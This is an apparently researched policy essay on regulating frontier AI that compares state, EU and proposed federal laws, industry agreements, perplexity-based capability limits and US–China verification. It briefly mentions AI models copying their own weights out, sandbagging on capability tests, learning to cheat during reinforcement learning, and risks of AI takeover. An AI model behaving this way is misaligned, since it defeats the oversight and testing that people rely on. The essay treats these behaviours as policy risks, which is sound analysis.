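If Anthropic held back each new model until METR had reported on it, its competitors could use the time to catch up. A law that made every developer wait would remove this disadvantage. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a developer to get official permission before training, using or releasing such a model.

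### Laws already passed

California's frontier act, SB 53, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer must publish a report on such a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when releasing it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in that report. Every three months, normally, they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about the risks from internal use. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The state can therefore punish a company for a false or missing report, but it can't make the company withhold a model that an honest report shows to be dangerous.

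An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its 2025 RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's. From January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also chosen transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

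The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, hold back if a model exceeds that level, and normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though the act still binds it.

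Under the code, the company judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the developer 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power isn't a gate, because a model stays on sale until the Commission intervenes. The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it gives the Commission much less power over a model that a developer uses only inside its California offices.

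California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $5 billion a year earns in less than two hours. Europe's fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. If a six-week delay reduced a company's revenue by a quarter during those weeks, the company would lose about as much by waiting as by paying the European fine. The European fine can therefore exceed the cost of many delays, while California's deters companies mainly through embarrassment.

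### Who could stop a model under the federal bills?

Congress has moved quickly towards stricter rules. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House released a draft that would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. None of the bills has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

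Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for harm to third parties caused by their models' unintended actions.

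Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and they would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Commerce Secretary. Under the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, nearly three quarters of the daily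 revenue of a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

Trahan revised the bill in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the new version adds an Office of AI Security, embedded access for the verifiers, and fines over near misses.

Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

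| Proposal | Who can stop a model? | At what stage? | On what grounds? | What if officials do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Release | The developer has not obtained approval | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Release, or earlier in an emergency | It seems unacceptably dangerous | A model that meets the standards can probably go ahead |
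| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk | Work continues, and existing orders expire |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | A court, at the government's request | Release, judging by Anthropic's June proposal | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes ahead |
| Amodei's principles | The government | Training or release | Unacceptable risk | The model goes ahead, after a wait before it can help build its successor |

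Only the MONITOR Act contains a full decision gate, since a model stays unreleased if nobody acts. But the gate applies at release, so it would not have stopped the internal model behind the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had urged the Senate to do in September. A law that combined the MONITOR Act's default of no release with the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be stronger than either bill.

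"Imminent" is a demanding standard. An official who thinks a model has a 10% chance of escaping within a year may consider that intolerable but be unable to show that a catastrophe is imminent. As with Challenger, the side that has to prove its case will lose when the evidence is mixed. A high standard is easier to defend for an emergency order, which can shut down a company's main business overnight, than for an ordinary review. Bureau of AI also points out that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" don't specify what evidence would be enough. A law could name sufficient evidence in advance, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

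The SAFE AI Act would also let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. They think the bill's biggest problem is timing, because most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the rules would start in July 2028, by which time the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to have replaced the companies' human researchers.

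California may act sooner. In November, the state recommended binding safety standards, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap how far AI systems may improve themselves. The governor-elect has promised to work on these proposals with the legislature starting in January.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. It proposed that qualified outsiders test them for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and that the government be able to block their deployment. By November, Amodei also wanted to control the speed of development, and he proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators.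 The law would also prevent full recursive self-improvement, his term for AI systems building ever better successors without people, and would pace AI development overall.

The main speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. If each generation has to wait 60 days before it can work on the next, at most six generations are possible in a year, or four with a 90-day wait. Companies don't produce major new models much faster than that today, so the rule would slow them little at first. It would matter much more if automated researchers could otherwise produce a new generation every few weeks.

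Over the summer, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a stricter version, under which companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Customers would then normally get a new model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society time to notice its effects. People who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly might accept this rule, because it would make little difference if they were right.

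The same proposal would limit how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its rivals. Auditors inside the company would check the rest.

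Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He adds, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued if it fails to take reasonable care. On state law, this position is tougher than the bill Anthropic was circulating six weeks earlier. The rewritten bill, when published, will show which position Anthropic means to defend.

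### Could the companies simply agree?

Companies could also try to bind one another without waiting for Congress. In September, OpenAI proposed working with other leading developers on "industry-led standards" and supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

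Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree to delay releasing their models. They can fairly safely agree to test their models in the same way. But American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement among competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. A promise among rivals to release their models later looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Executives who join such an agreement can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

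Good intentions are a poor defence against antitrust charges. In 1978, a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies would be holding back something dangerous, not something useful as the carmakers were, but judges will be reluctant to let competitors make that distinction themselves.

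A government could remove most of this antitrust risk. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, though this doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Congress can also grant an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for AI could cover only the timing of models above a capability threshold, require an official to attend the companies' meetings, and exclude prices and pay. A regulator could more simply consult the companies and then set the limit itself, because the companies would not have to agree to anything with each other.

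### A limit measured by prediction

Altman and Brockman would probably need such help for the plan they published on November 30, because they ask companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If the tokens that actually came next had been given probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

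(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest score a model may have.

Perplexity on hidden text has some advantages as a limit. It falls fairly smoothly during pretraining, so a company can see the limit coming and stop before reaching it. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. But companies would have to use the same hidden text and the same units. If one model splits each word into 1.5 tokens on average, a perplexity of 4 per token equals 8 per word, so that model predicts much worse than one with a perplexity of 4 per word.

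Kaplan offered to collaborate on measurement but objected to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so the score would not reflect the change. A company could also game the measure by training a model to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its other skills.

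His most serious objection is that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because they could use it to make models more capable without reaching the limit. This could slow the safer stage of training and speed up the riskier one, in which models sometimes learn to cheat.

Perplexity might still work as one of several limits. The AI Futures Project suggests a broad index of capabilities that includes some private tests and focuses on the ability to automate AI research. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and checking the company's research records.

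### What would have to be verified abroad?

American law can't stop a laboratory in Shanghai, so a limit that binds Chinese developers too would have to be agreed between the American and Chinese governments. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A chip of the kind companies used in 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes around 32,000 chips working for 90 days. Those chips need about 45 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings and their cooling equipment, and power companies know who uses that much electricity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also register each chip at the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims.

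Finding a computing site doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. This would let them check the size of a run without watching all of it, but both countries would have to trust the chips and protect the secrets in the records.

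Smaller sites will become harder to monitor. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that once needed 32,000 chips will need only about 3,600 after two years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspectors would have to cover more sites each time. Reinforcement learning is also easier than pretraining to spread across many places. Developing research ideas doesn't require a large site, so a country could keep every declared chip within the rules and still make progress. Inspectors could slow a violation and make it more expensive, but they couldn't rule out a small one. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections would help uncover violations that satellites can't detect.

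In September 2026, the United States and China took a much smaller step. During a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, according to a footnote by Amodei, who applauds both. The hotline could keep one side from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. Limits on AI would probably have to come faster than limits on missiles did. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

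### The case against compulsory gates

The Trump administration has argued for speed. Its priority is for the United States to win the AI race, particularly against China, and to remove rules it considers burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. If so, every month of delay at home risks giving these advantages to China, and differing state laws add to the delay.

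The administration's actions in 2026 were less one-sided. It restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and had OpenAI seek approval for each customer. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this approach into law. The White House evidently accepts that some models shouldn't go on sale immediately, but it still disagrees with supporters of gates, largely about whether a standing rule should decide which ones.

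The AI Futures Project responds to the worry about China by arguing that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and, Mowshowitz notes, supports three bills for that purpose. But copying explains only part of China's progress, so a long American slowdown would eventually let China catch up.

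As an example, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China might cut this to about 40%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together reach about 42%. The group admits that this is an enormous risk for a law to permit. If these guesses are roughly right, American law alone may be worth having but can't make the danger small. The group would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, and might relax it if China sped up.

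Critics on both left and right also expect large companies to capture the regulator, because these companies have the experts, the lobbyists and the best access to evidence, and can afford paperwork that a start-up can't. The AI Futures Project agrees that companies will press assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Exempting small companies is part of the answer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending to hire a verifier. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. These reports would expose capture more reliably than they would prevent it, particularly if developers continued to choose their own verifiers.

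Some people fear the government more than the companies. An official who can block any model can punish a company for its politics or demand favours in return for approval. This fear is plausible because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Amodei would confine the blocking power to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would let companies challenge an order in court and would require every order to be sent to Congress. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed limit on computing applies equally to all frontier companies, whereas a limit based on experts' estimates of risk makes it easier for a hostile government to single out one company. It still considers the risk-based limit better if honest and competent people run it, because it rewards companies for becoming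 safer and not just for going slower.

If AI would speed up the discovery of cures, delaying it will also cause some people to die who would otherwise have lived. Suppose a six-month delay costs 500,000 lives. It would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than one in 16,000. The case for delay is therefore strong if the extra time reduces the risk, but there is no case for it if companies merely wait. Most of the proposals would also leave existing models in use. Under the limit on computing, companies would have to devote more of their chips to customers, so people could use current AI for medical research during the delay.

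Finally, officials may lack the skill to judge frontier models. Amodei acknowledges the old argument that regulators often lack the information they need. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for relying heavily on a new under secretary, whose office it created in a single line of definitions, and for giving that official 180 days to write all the required rules. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, as saying that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But verifiers who compete for a developer's business may also compete to be lenient, so someone other than the developer would have to assign them.

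The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing market. It warns that a gate binds only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Suppose companies finish fifteen new models a year and the agency can examine ten. Under a licensing law, the other five must wait, which gives their developers a reason to lobby for a bigger agency. If the law only lets officials block a model, those five go into use without government review.
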